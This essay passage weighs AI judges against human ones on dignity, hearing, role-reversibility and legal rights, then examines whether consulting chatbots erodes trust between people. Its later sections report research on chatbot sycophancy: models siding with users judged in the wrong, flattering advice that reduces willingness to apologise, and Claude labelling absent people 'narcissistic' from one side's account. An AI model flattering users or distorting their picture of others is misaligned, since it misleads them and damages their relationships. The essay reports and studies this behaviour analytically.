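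European human-rights law contains a version of this idea. Górski (2023) explains in *Why a Human Court?* that the European Court of Human Rights considers a trial fair only if the parties were truly "heard", meaning that the court properly examined their submissions. This duty is separate from the duty to give reasons, so a court could give adequate reasons for its judgment and still have failed to hear a party.

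Górski thinks that AI judges could be as independent and impartial as human ones, given the right technical safeguards. He doubts that they could examine complicated evidence properly or sense how much exaggeration a society tolerates in public criticism, though he admits that many people can't assess evidence properly either. These doubts are about performance, so they would no longer apply if AI became good at these tasks, and he was writing about the AI of 2023, which was much weaker than today's.

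A more durable objection is that an AI may not understand the person it is judging. If Farida explains that her work suffered while her father was dying, she may want somebody to grasp what that was like. Afrouzi's syntax monster would react to her every word without grasping any of them. Philosophers disagree about whether language models understand anything, and the strength of the objection depends on the answer. In a weaker sense, Farida is heard if saying something different and relevant would have changed the decision, which researchers can test. Suttle and Lillis found that the substance of an argument had some effect on language models' verdicts, so the models can pass that test at least sometimes.

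Some judges think people benefit from being heard in ways that a correct result can't provide. In a 2025 study, researchers interviewed twelve British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. According to Smith, in *No judicial drones*, several said that in some cases a human judge is vital for emotional closure and a sense of dignity. They spoke of the catharsis of a trial, after which the loser can say "I understand why I lost". Judges have an obvious interest in believing that human judges are needed, but they also speak from experience of seeing many people lose.

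### Changing places

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines became better at it. They find the usual defence, that people catch disastrous mistakes machines miss, plausible for now but expect it to become less convincing.

They argue instead from equality. Citizens of a democracy govern themselves, so nobody has a natural right to judge anybody else. One citizen can judge another without ranking above her only if their roles could be reversed. A machine can't go to prison or lose its children, so it can't trade places with the person it judges. Its verdict, however accurate, is therefore imposed on citizens from outside rather than being an exercise of their self-rule.

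Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the jury trial. Jurors live under the law they apply, and any of them might be the next defendant, which gives them reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I". They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants. A sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that being able to change places also makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

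It is unclear how realistic the possibility of a judge changing places with the person judged has to be. A rich judge will almost certainly never face eviction for unpaid rent, and the fact that he could in theory does little for the tenant in front of him. But if the possibility has to be realistic, many human judges fail to meet the requirement, as machines do. Jurors are more likely to meet it because they come from the general public.

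Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), who invented the syntax monster and is himself critical of AI judges, raises another objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve by other means. One of these ends might be restraint, since a judge who could one day be tried has a reason not to make punishments cruel. A machine has no position of its own to protect, so the people who need restraining are those who design and choose it, and they could be made subject to its decisions. For example, legislators could be sentenced by the system they adopted, and the directors of Ruth's firm could let their system decide their own promotions.

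Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that this would make people equal when they choose the system, but that the system judging a defendant would still not be her equal. Whether that is a loss depends on whether it is valuable in itself that a judge and a defendant could change places, or only because this prevents abuses.

### The dignity of the judge's office

Machines may also affect the dignity of the people who used to decide. In a 2026 article, Tamez and Symons argue that technology can reduce the dignity that goes with a role but not the worth that every human being has, although people can use it in ways that fail to respect that worth. They imagine a stranger who spits near the feet of an appeals judge without knowing who she is. He insults her as a member of the community, but her dignity as a judge is intact. That dignity depends on her appointment, on customs such as robes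 and forms of address, and on how well she does her job.

A large part of a judge's job is working out reasons and giving them. Tamez and Symons argue that if an opaque system supplies the answer, the judge becomes an overseer of its output and may lose the ability to check it. She also risks looking passive if she follows the system and irrational if she rejects it. Software can't replace a respected colleague who presses her to think again, because she can ignore software without embarrassment. The people she judges are also worse off, because they can't challenge reasoning that nobody can explain to them. Tamez and Symons would still let judges use AI roughly as they use clerks, as long as it explains its suggestions and the judge makes the decision.

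They consider the objection that better results, such as fewer people in prison, would justify lowering the status of judges. They answer that the benefits so far are too small, and that sentencing involves much more than estimating risk. The answer about benefits depends on evidence that could change. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right about bail, an algorithm could keep many defendants out of jail without more crime, and a defendant kept out of jail this way might reasonably care more about that than about the status of judges.

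Tamez and Symons also give the example of Richard Posner, a famous appeals judge and the father of Eric Posner. He retired partly because he thought his colleagues treated people without lawyers with disdain. By Tamez and Symons's own account, then, judges can damage the office without AI. They defend judges who think about each case and explain their decisions, and not every human judge does that.

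### An attentive judge, a bored judge and a machine

Suppose Leon has admitted a burglary and tells the court that he stole to pay a drug dealer who was threatening his brother. He gets 18 months in prison and a page of reasons, which states that threats of this kind deserve some weight. Suppose also that any of three deciders could have given him the same prison term and the same reasons.

The attentive judge listens to Leon, wonders how serious the threat was and adjusts the sentence for it. The bored judge thinks about lunch, gives Leon his usual sentence for burglary and attaches his standard page, which happens to mention threats from dealers. The machine processes everything Leon said and produces the sentence and the page.

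| Leon's possible complaint | Attentive judge | Bored judge | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It treated me as a statistic | No | Yes | Depends on which facts it weighs |
| It didn't hear me | No | Yes | It responded to my words but may not have understood them |
| It could never be in my place | No | No | Yes |

Leon has a serious complaint against the bored judge, even though the sentence was right, because nothing Leon said could have made any difference. Górski contrasts duly considering a case with "dully considering" it. A judge who did the latter would break the European duty to hear the parties, however good his written reasons. The judge also insulted Leon in a way the machine did not, because he could have listened and didn't bother. Strawson thought people rightly resent that sort of attitude.

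The bored judge passes the test of role-reversibility, because in theory he could be put on trial himself one day. This didn't help Leon, because the judge never thought about it. The possibility of changing places can make a judge more careful or humane only if he thinks of it, so even on this complaint, much of the value of role-reversibility seems to come from the judge's attention.

For most of what Leon could want, it therefore matters more that his case gets attention than that a human decides it. If he had to choose between the bored judge and the machine before he knew the result, he should probably choose the machine, because the judge is right only by luck in this example and in reality would often be wrong.

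A machine that attends to everything in a defendant's case may still be unable to condemn him as a person can. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from other penalties, such as parking fines, because it expresses condemnation. Blame from a fellow citizen, who has to obey the same law, means something that a machine's output doesn't. Role-reversibility therefore has some weight of its own in criminal cases, but much less in decisions about loans or promotions, since a bank that turns somebody down isn't blaming him for anything.

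### Sparing people humiliation

Some people are tired of being judged by other people. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested in 1977 that law might seem more impartial to ordinary citizens if computers took over large parts of it. He wrote that a computer would reach the same result whatever the litigant's race, wealth or deference, unless somebody had programmed it to be biased. A litigant who shows little deference, whether from not knowing how to address a judge or from being too angry to be polite, may get a worse hearing from a person but not from a formula.

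In one of the experiments Florian Pethig and Julia Kroenung reported in 2022, unemployed women could have either an algorithm or a person assess their chances of finding work. They were more likely to choose the algorithm if the person was a man than if the person was a woman. Another experiment suggested that women saw the algorithm as more objective than a man would be. Choosing the algorithm was consistent with caring about dignity, because these women expected it to treat them with less prejudice. A right to a human decision might have led to a worse decision for them.

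Machines can also spare people embarrassment. Gale Lucas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people interviewed about their health by an on-screen character were less afraid of revealing things about themselves when they believed a computer controlled it than when they believed a person did. Someone who has to explain debts or incontinence to get a benefit might likewise be glad that nobody is watching. But the experiment was about disclosure, and people who find it easier to tell a computer their secrets may not want it to make decisions about them.

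The women in Pethig and Kroenung's experiment were counting on the algorithm to be fair, but several of the language models that Lerman and Dover tested lent women less money than men. An agency that removes the human official can also still humiliate people. In *The Decent Society* (1996), Avishai Margalit argued that institutions should not humiliate people. He thought that only human beings can cause humiliation, but that they can do so without intending to. An agency that makes a disabled man repeat his symptoms to a system that keeps misunderstanding him has humiliated him, although no one there meant to.

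### How fair people think machines are

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people regard machine judges as less fair than human ones. In September 2020 they had 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and who always lost. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described both as highly competent. Some participants read that John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Some also read that anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. In March 2021 a further 5,086 people read only the bail story. The table shows how much each feature changed people's ratings of the procedure's fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7.

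| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning would together raise perceived fairness by 0.582 points if their effects add up, almost exactly the amount by which using an algorithm instead of a human judge lowers it. People would then see a machine that offered both as about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, but less fair than a human judge who offered both.

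The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having somebody listen to one's argument. That may be true for people in court, but participants who read about John credited the algorithm with hearing him, and the experiments detected no difference between the value of a hearing before an algorithm and before a judge. Participants also marked down a decision-maker for being an algorithm by amounts that did not differ measurably between a dispute over a camera and a sentence for manslaughter. If people thought that only humans may condemn, one would expect a larger markdown for the manslaughter sentence.

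Chen and colleagues also examined what might explain the gap. It seemed to have more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether John had a voice or the decision-maker understood him. If so, the gap might close as people learn how accurate machines are. But the analysis was exploratory, and it relied on answers that people gave together, so somebody who dislikes robot judges for any reason might also rate them as less accurate.

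In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how fair people find a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, this arrangement eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human judge barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human supervisor makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

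Leon's case suggests almost the opposite. His bored judge wronged him by being inattentive, yet most of these participants were content with a judge who gave a case hardly any attention. They may think that a human presence is what counts, or they may not have imagined what a brief review would be like for the person being judged.

### Explanations and faces

In a study described in ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, while emotional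 trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says an explanation shows people that the court respects their need to understand the decision. This fits the idea that dignity means being reasoned with. However, a general explanation of how the AI works discouraged appeals nearly as much as an explanation of the particular result, although it gives the loser no way to tell whether the court got his case right. It can therefore harm him by persuading him not to appeal a wrong ruling.

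In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 people do a job interview with a lifelike AI interviewer that answered in real time and looked like a black or white man or woman. Only the interviewer's appearance varied, and everyone received the same scripted rejection. Trust was high after the interview, whatever the interviewer looked like. After the rejection, people whose interviewer was of another race suspected more ethnic bias. People who shared only their race or only their sex with the interviewer thought the process less fair than people who shared both or neither.

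Nobody had predicted that last result, and the study had 215 people in four groups, so the finding needs replicating. But the face on the screen didn't affect the decision, so it can't have made the rejection more or less fair. Enkelejda Kasneci, one of the researchers, concludes that an unbiased system "may still be perceived as unfair" (Nordqvist, 2026, *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews*). By the same reasoning, a firm could choose a face that makes a biased system seem fairer.

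People's perceptions are therefore poor evidence of whether a decision respected their dignity. If Leon never found out about the lunch, he would think the bored judge had treated him well, just as someone whose flatmate secretly reads her diary doesn't know she has cause to complain. Margalit defined humiliation as something that gives a person a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured, and that reason and the feeling of humiliation can each occur without the other.

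Perceptions are still useful for predicting whether people will obey a court or apply to a firm again. They can also be a clue that something is wrong. Black liberals were less reassured than others by a human who signs off on an algorithm's sentence, and they may have a more realistic idea of how much difference that approval makes. But nearly all these participants were judging an invented case with nothing at stake. Evidence from people who have lost a job or a court case because of a machine's decision would be much more useful.

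### Legal rights to a human decision

One of the British judges told the researchers, "We want a decision, as a matter of principle, made by a human being." Others were less concerned about small claims. One contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with sending someone to prison or taking away her children. European law similarly distinguishes between decisions by how much they matter.

European law has long limited automated decisions about people. A French statute of 1978 barred courts from basing any decision about a person's conduct on an automated profile of his personality. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online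 credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Farida would therefore get a hearing under Article 22, but possibly only after the system had rejected her.

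A firm might try to avoid all this by having somebody approve the system's recommendations, so that the decision is no longer fully automated. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires more than token approval: the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her, and it replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, even though the lender would be unable to explain it. By the same logic, the company that sold Ruth's firm its system might be making the promotion decisions if Ruth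 nearly always follows the system's ranking.

In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation they can understand of how a system used their data. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to learn which procedure and principles had actually led to the result, and that a formula alone was not enough. Such an explanation is closer to the explanation of a particular result in the Dublin study than to a general description of the software.

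More recent changes favour automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a machine's decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, went further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations leave most significant decisions entirely to machines, as long as they tell the person and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision might still count as automated if an official approved it with little thought.

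California has moved the other way on firing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on workplace algorithms in October 2025, but in 2026 the state banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Someone who loses her job can also lose her home, so it makes sense to start there, although the ban doesn't help Farida, who has only missed a promotion. It is also easier for such a ban to ensure that a human makes the decision than to ensure that the human considers it carefully. If a manager could comply by approving forty dismissals in a morning, the people dismissed would be no better off than Leon was with his bored judge.

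## Asking a machine instead of a person

Farida has no say in whether her firm lets a system choose between her and Owen, but she can choose whether to ask a chatbot that evening if she should complain. She might once have asked a friend. Many people now take such questions to chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which sums up a year of surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 67% used AI for emotional support at least once a month and 15% did so daily. Some may have talked to their friends as much as before. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to AI instead of real people for "serious conversations".

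One fear is trust displacement, in which people come to trust one another less because they turn to machines instead.

### How asking less could mean trusting less

Spelled out, the fear is about a causal chain.

1. People ask machines for advice, and so ask each other less.
2. They then have fewer occasions to make themselves vulnerable to someone and find that person reliable.
3. They get less practice in judging whom to trust.
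4. As a result, they trust one another less.

Suppose Farida used to ask Owen how to deal with angry clients. By asking, she admitted she was struggling, and he could have told others. He kept it to himself and his advice worked, so she learned that he was discreet and good with clients. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get equally good advice, but she learns nothing about Owen.

A standard rule of probability gives a rough estimate of what she loses. Suppose she starts with no idea how reliable Owen is and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If he then comes through k times out of n, the chance she should give him of doing so next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is 11/12, or 92%, if he has come through ten times out of ten, but only 75% if he has done so two times out of two.

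But if Owen is a gossip who proves reliable only two times in ten, her estimate will fall to 25%, whereas it would have stayed at 50% if she had never asked him. Asking less therefore leaves trust lower in people who would have turned out better than expected, and higher in those who would have turned out worse. It reduces trust overall only if most people are more reliable than those who hardly know them assume, which may well be true of colleagues and friends.

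### Time with chatbots and time with people

The best evidence is on whether using AI goes with seeing less of other people, an early step in the chain. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

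People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Those who used it longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, 0.10 for dependence and −0.05 for socialising, and all three are very unlikely to be due to chance.

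However, participants chose how long to talk, so a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the declines.

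The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also less dependent on the chatbot, so confiding in a chatbot isn't obviously what makes people depend on it. Voice users were less lonely than text users at the same level of use, though this advantage disappeared among people who talked for longer.

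*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who kept using social chatbots between two surveys. Heavier use was associated with lower well-being, and spending less time with people in person accounted for a small part of that association (a coefficient of −0.02, compared with −0.11 for everything else). The figures for in-person time and well-being both come from the later survey, so lower well-being may have led people to spend less time with others, rather than the reverse.

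The experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers decided how long each participant would go without AI. They assigned 306 people to two weeks and 319 to one day. As they had predicted, loneliness fell more in the two-week group (a coefficient of −0.099). If the extra time without AI had no effect, a difference that large would arise about 3% of the time. The two-week group also socialised more, with no change in their working hours. They seemed more satisfied with their social lives too, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

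The participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have planned other activities to replace it. They gave it up for every purpose, including work and entertainment, so the experiment doesn't show that they took their personal questions back to their friends. Still, it is good evidence that AI use can reduce contact between people, at least over two weeks.

### Advice that takes the user's side

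People also find out whether they can count on each other by quarrelling and making up. Chatbots may make this less likely because of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 2,000 forum posts in which people described a dispute and asked whether they had behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When asked for more general advice, models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

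They then ran two experiments to test how such advice affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel and either a flattering reply from an AI or a franker one, then imagined being the person who had asked. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a flattering or a franker chatbot. The table shows how much the flattering version changed average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

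| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, as one would expect, since participants already had a view of it. Even so, after one conversation they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. This may be because the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants nevertheless thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

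Advice from a chatbot can damage trust even between people who see each other every day. Suppose Farida snapped at Owen after the promotion and asks a flattering chatbot about it. If she then decides she was right and never apologises, Owen has less reason to trust her, even though he never consulted a chatbot himself.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. They compared one chatbot with another, and their human advisers were mostly professional columnists and strangers whose answers other readers had voted for. The experiments show that a flattering chatbot does worse than a frank one, but not that it does worse than Farida's best friend, since friends often take our side too.

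*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during a week in December 2025. The researchers, who work mainly at Anthropic, studied how often a conversation could disempower the user by leaving her with false beliefs, replacing her moral judgments with the AI's, or leading her to act against her own values. Claude Opus 4.5 read the conversations and rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

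Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. When Claude risked giving people a distorted picture, it was most often of what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In some conversations it called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account of them, and in others it wrote messages that users apparently sent word for word.

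Sharma and colleagues found clear signs of actual harm much less often. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false picture of reality, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message they later regretted because "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not tell it so. The 8% could be too high or too low, because the rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale. It could still rate a conversation moderate when a person would rate it mild.

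Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to others, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer flattery. Among the conversations that users rated, risky ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Nobody has made a similar count of how often friends call an absent person a narcissist, so we can't tell from these numbers whether Claude is a worse confidant than a person.

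### Losing the ability to judge others

There is much less evidence that people who ask machines get worse at judging whom to trust. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* that language models weaken this ability in a different way. An employer could learn something from a good reference letter partly because it took effort to write. If anybody can generate one in 30 seconds, the employer learns little from it. They similarly argue that online reviews help strangers trust each other only as long as fakes are hard to produce.

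This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it applies better to strangers than to friends, whom we judge mainly by what they do. The remedy Powers and colleagues suggest for reference letters is for the employer to phone the referee, which might even bring people into closer contact.

Their comparison with pocket calculators is more about practice. Pupils normally get a calculator after they have learned some arithmetic, so they can tell when an answer looks wrong, but anyone who can type can use a language model. By the same reasoning, a woman of 50 who asks a chatbot about a quarrel can compare its answer with decades of experience of people, which a boy of 13 doesn't have. If lack of practice weakens people's judgment of each other, the effect should appear first among the young.

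The claim that asking machines makes people trust each other less is still a hypothesis, though there may soon be evidence on it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial, due to run until December 2026, on whether months of using language models change how people see others and how willing they are to help or harm them. The researchers suggest that other people may come to seem less capable next to a machine that knows so much, and that users may start to prefer company that aims to please them, but they write that little is known about any of this.

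### Whether distrust comes first

Perhaps people turn to machines because they already distrust one another. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia (average age 19) whom they would turn to in 30 situations. The choices were an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant such as Alexa, a peer, an adult or a priest. Some questions were factual, such as when the light bulb was invented, and others were personal, such as what to do about wanting revenge.

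In a study by Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. They chose AI 74% of the time in one group of nine situations, which included many factual questions. They preferred people for social and moral matters. In three situations where most students preferred AI, those who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

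The pattern was weak. Given one student who chose AI and one who didn't, the statistical model would have identified the one who chose AI between 54% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On another measure, average precision, ranking students at random would score about the same as the share who chose AI, which was about three quarters in the situations where AI was popular. The model scored about 0.87 on this measure, which is why Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call its performance strong, but much of that score reflects how many students chose AI.

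The study also didn't measure whether the students' trust in people or in AI rose or fell, because they answered everything in a single class session. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas mention trust displacement only in their conclusion, as a danger to guard against. Their own theory is the reverse, that distrusting people leads to choosing AI, and a single set of answers can't confirm that order either. A student who had spent a year consulting ChatGPT and drifted away from her friends might have given the same answers as one who had never trusted her friends.

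Trust between people may also be falling for reasons that have little to do with AI. Security Management's *Trust Shrinks Beyond Grievance into Insular Camps, Global Survey Finds* (2026) describes the latest Edelman Trust Barometer, a long-running international survey. The survey found people increasingly reluctant to trust anyone different from them, and attributed this to economic uncertainty, fear and pessimism. Someone who has withdrawn from her neighbours for these reasons might well find a chatbot easier to talk to.

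Both explanations could be true, and each could reinforce the other. A person who distrusts her colleagues asks a chatbot instead, so she never finds out that one of them would have helped, and she goes on distrusting them. In the experiment in which people gave up AI, the researchers changed only AI use and contact rose, so distrust can't be the whole explanation for reduced contact. To settle the question about trust, researchers would have to repeat the experiment and ask participants, before and after, how much they trust particular friends and colleagues.

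### What the 58% measures

The widely repeated claim that 58% of people trust chatbots more than politicians appears to be a mistake. The figure comes from Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports on the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants. It gives the same two separate figures as Project Liberty: 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trust elected officials. In its own summary of the year, however, the Collective Intelligence Project states that 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives.

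These are different claims. If each person either trusts something or doesn't, and everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, then 58 − 28 = 30% would trust only the chatbot. The share would reach 58% only if no participant trusted both. Answers on a finer scale might give another number, but it can't be calculated from two separate percentages. The 58% is best read as the share who trusted their chatbot in one round of the survey. Even that is on the high side, since the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% for three rounds combined.

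The surveys included one direct comparison, a question about whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. In the fourth round, 38% agreed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reported that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. The rise doesn't seem to have continued, since the Project found 36.6% agreement in the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants.

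The ninth round also shows that this trust rarely extends to letting AI make decisions. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them, while 49.7% wanted one that would help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 70.6% thought it should never set a criminal sentence. But many would rather get help from AI than from a person. For decisions about local services, 46.7% chose help from AI and 35.8% chose help from people. For decisions about spending local taxes, the figures were 47.8% and 28%.

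The participants weren't typical of the world's population. In the ninth round, two thirds were under 35, and all had reliable internet access. Global results also hide large differences, since trust in AI is higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. More importantly, the questions compared chatbots with politicians, companies, doctors and religious leaders, not with friends or colleagues, so people who trust a chatbot more than a politician may still trust their friends and family as much as before.

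### Harari's paradox

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk given in Beijing, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2025) says he asks leaders of AI development why they are moving so fast despite the dangers. They answer that they can't trust their competitors to slow down. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent machines they are building, they assure him that they could. Harari finds this paradoxical because we have thousands of years of experience with human beings and almost none with such machines. He wants people to build more trust in one another before they build superintelligent AI.

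The developers' position is consistent. They could reply that they can design and test their own machine but have no influence over a rival's aims. Harari answers that AI can learn and change in ways its designers never intended. If he is right, the developers are wrong to be confident in their machine whether or not their rivals deserve trust, so the disagreement is about how well anyone can control such a machine.

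Another objection is that long experience with people sometimes justifies distrust. Philosophics' *The Trust Myth* criticizes a different remark of Harari's, that democracy runs on trust and dictatorship on terror. It argues that American institutions demanded trust from Black Americans, women and others while shutting them out. A similar point applies to his advice about AI. Someone whom officials have repeatedly cheated would be foolish to trust them more just because machines are also risky, unless the officials changed first.

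Harari was talking about people who build AI, but ordinary users' trust in it is also puzzling. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, far more users trust chatbots than trust the companies that make them. This is reasonable if they mean that a chatbot's answers have usually been useful, though that is closer to reliance than to trust. It is much harder to defend if they mean that the chatbot will put their interests first, because the company decides how to train it and can profit from keeping them talking.

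### People with nobody to ask

The chain assumes that someone who asks a machine would otherwise have asked a person. Many people have no one to ask, or are right to avoid the person they could ask. A man who thinks he drinks too much may not dare to tell his wife or his boss, and a woman with a controlling husband may get worse advice from him than from a chatbot. These people don't give up a good adviser when they ask a machine. The earlier finding that people disclosed more about their health when they believed they were talking to a computer suggests that some of them would ask a machine questions they would never ask a doctor.

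Talking to a chatbot can also relieve loneliness for a while. In a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session, and on most days they were less lonely afterwards than a comparison group. Loneliness fell in the comparison group too, so the chatbot can't account for the whole improvement. This is compatible with the newer finding that people became less lonely when they gave up AI, because each conversation may bring relief and still make the user less likely to ring a friend. The newer finding is also an average over several hundred people, so giving up AI could have made things worse for a few isolated ones.

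The public seems to distinguish between lonely older people and children. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked about AI companionship for a lonely older person, only 12.6% thought the risks generally outweighed the benefits, while nearly nine in ten worried about children becoming emotionally dependent on AI. These opinions agree with Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht's view of the widow and the adolescent, but they aren't evidence of what would happen.

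A chatbot can also encourage people to engage with each other. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 77.2% of participants said they would be more likely to get involved in a community decision if an AI report told them what it would mean for their household. People often overstate such intentions, and nearly half of the participants also said they stayed away partly because they believed their view would change nothing, which no report can fix. In private life, a man who first admits his drinking to a chatbot may then find it easier to tell a doctor.

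Much depends on whether the man goes on to tell somebody. According to Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026), most participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys counted AI as part of their emotional support but wanted to hide from friends and family how much they used it. If the man keeps both his drinking and his chatbot use secret, his friends can't help him or show that they wouldn't have judged him. A chatbot could encourage him to tell one of them. Likewise, Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to make up after a quarrel when they had used the franker version of a chatbot. But participants preferred the flattering version, so a company that sold the franker one might lose customers.

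## Letting a machine decide or speak between people

When Farida asks a chatbot whether to complain, she still has to deal with Ruth and Owen herself. Software can also take a more direct role between people by settling their dispute, monitoring whether they keep their promises, or writing what they say to each other.

### One thought too many

Friends owe each other a special concern that they don't owe to everybody, which philosophers call partiality. So freedom from favouritism, one of the arguments for machine judgment, often isn't an advantage between friends.

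In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might justify his saving her by a general rule that allows husbands to do so in such cases. Williams answered that this gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her because she was his wife, without first checking whether impartial morality allowed it.

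Michael Stocker made a similar point in the same year with a less dramatic case. You are bored in hospital, and Smith crosses town to see you. You thank him warmly, then gradually realize that he came because he thought it was his duty. The visit was a good deed, but it was worth less to you than you had thought. It would be worth no more to you if Smith had used an accurate system to work out that an hour with you did more good than an hour with any other patient.

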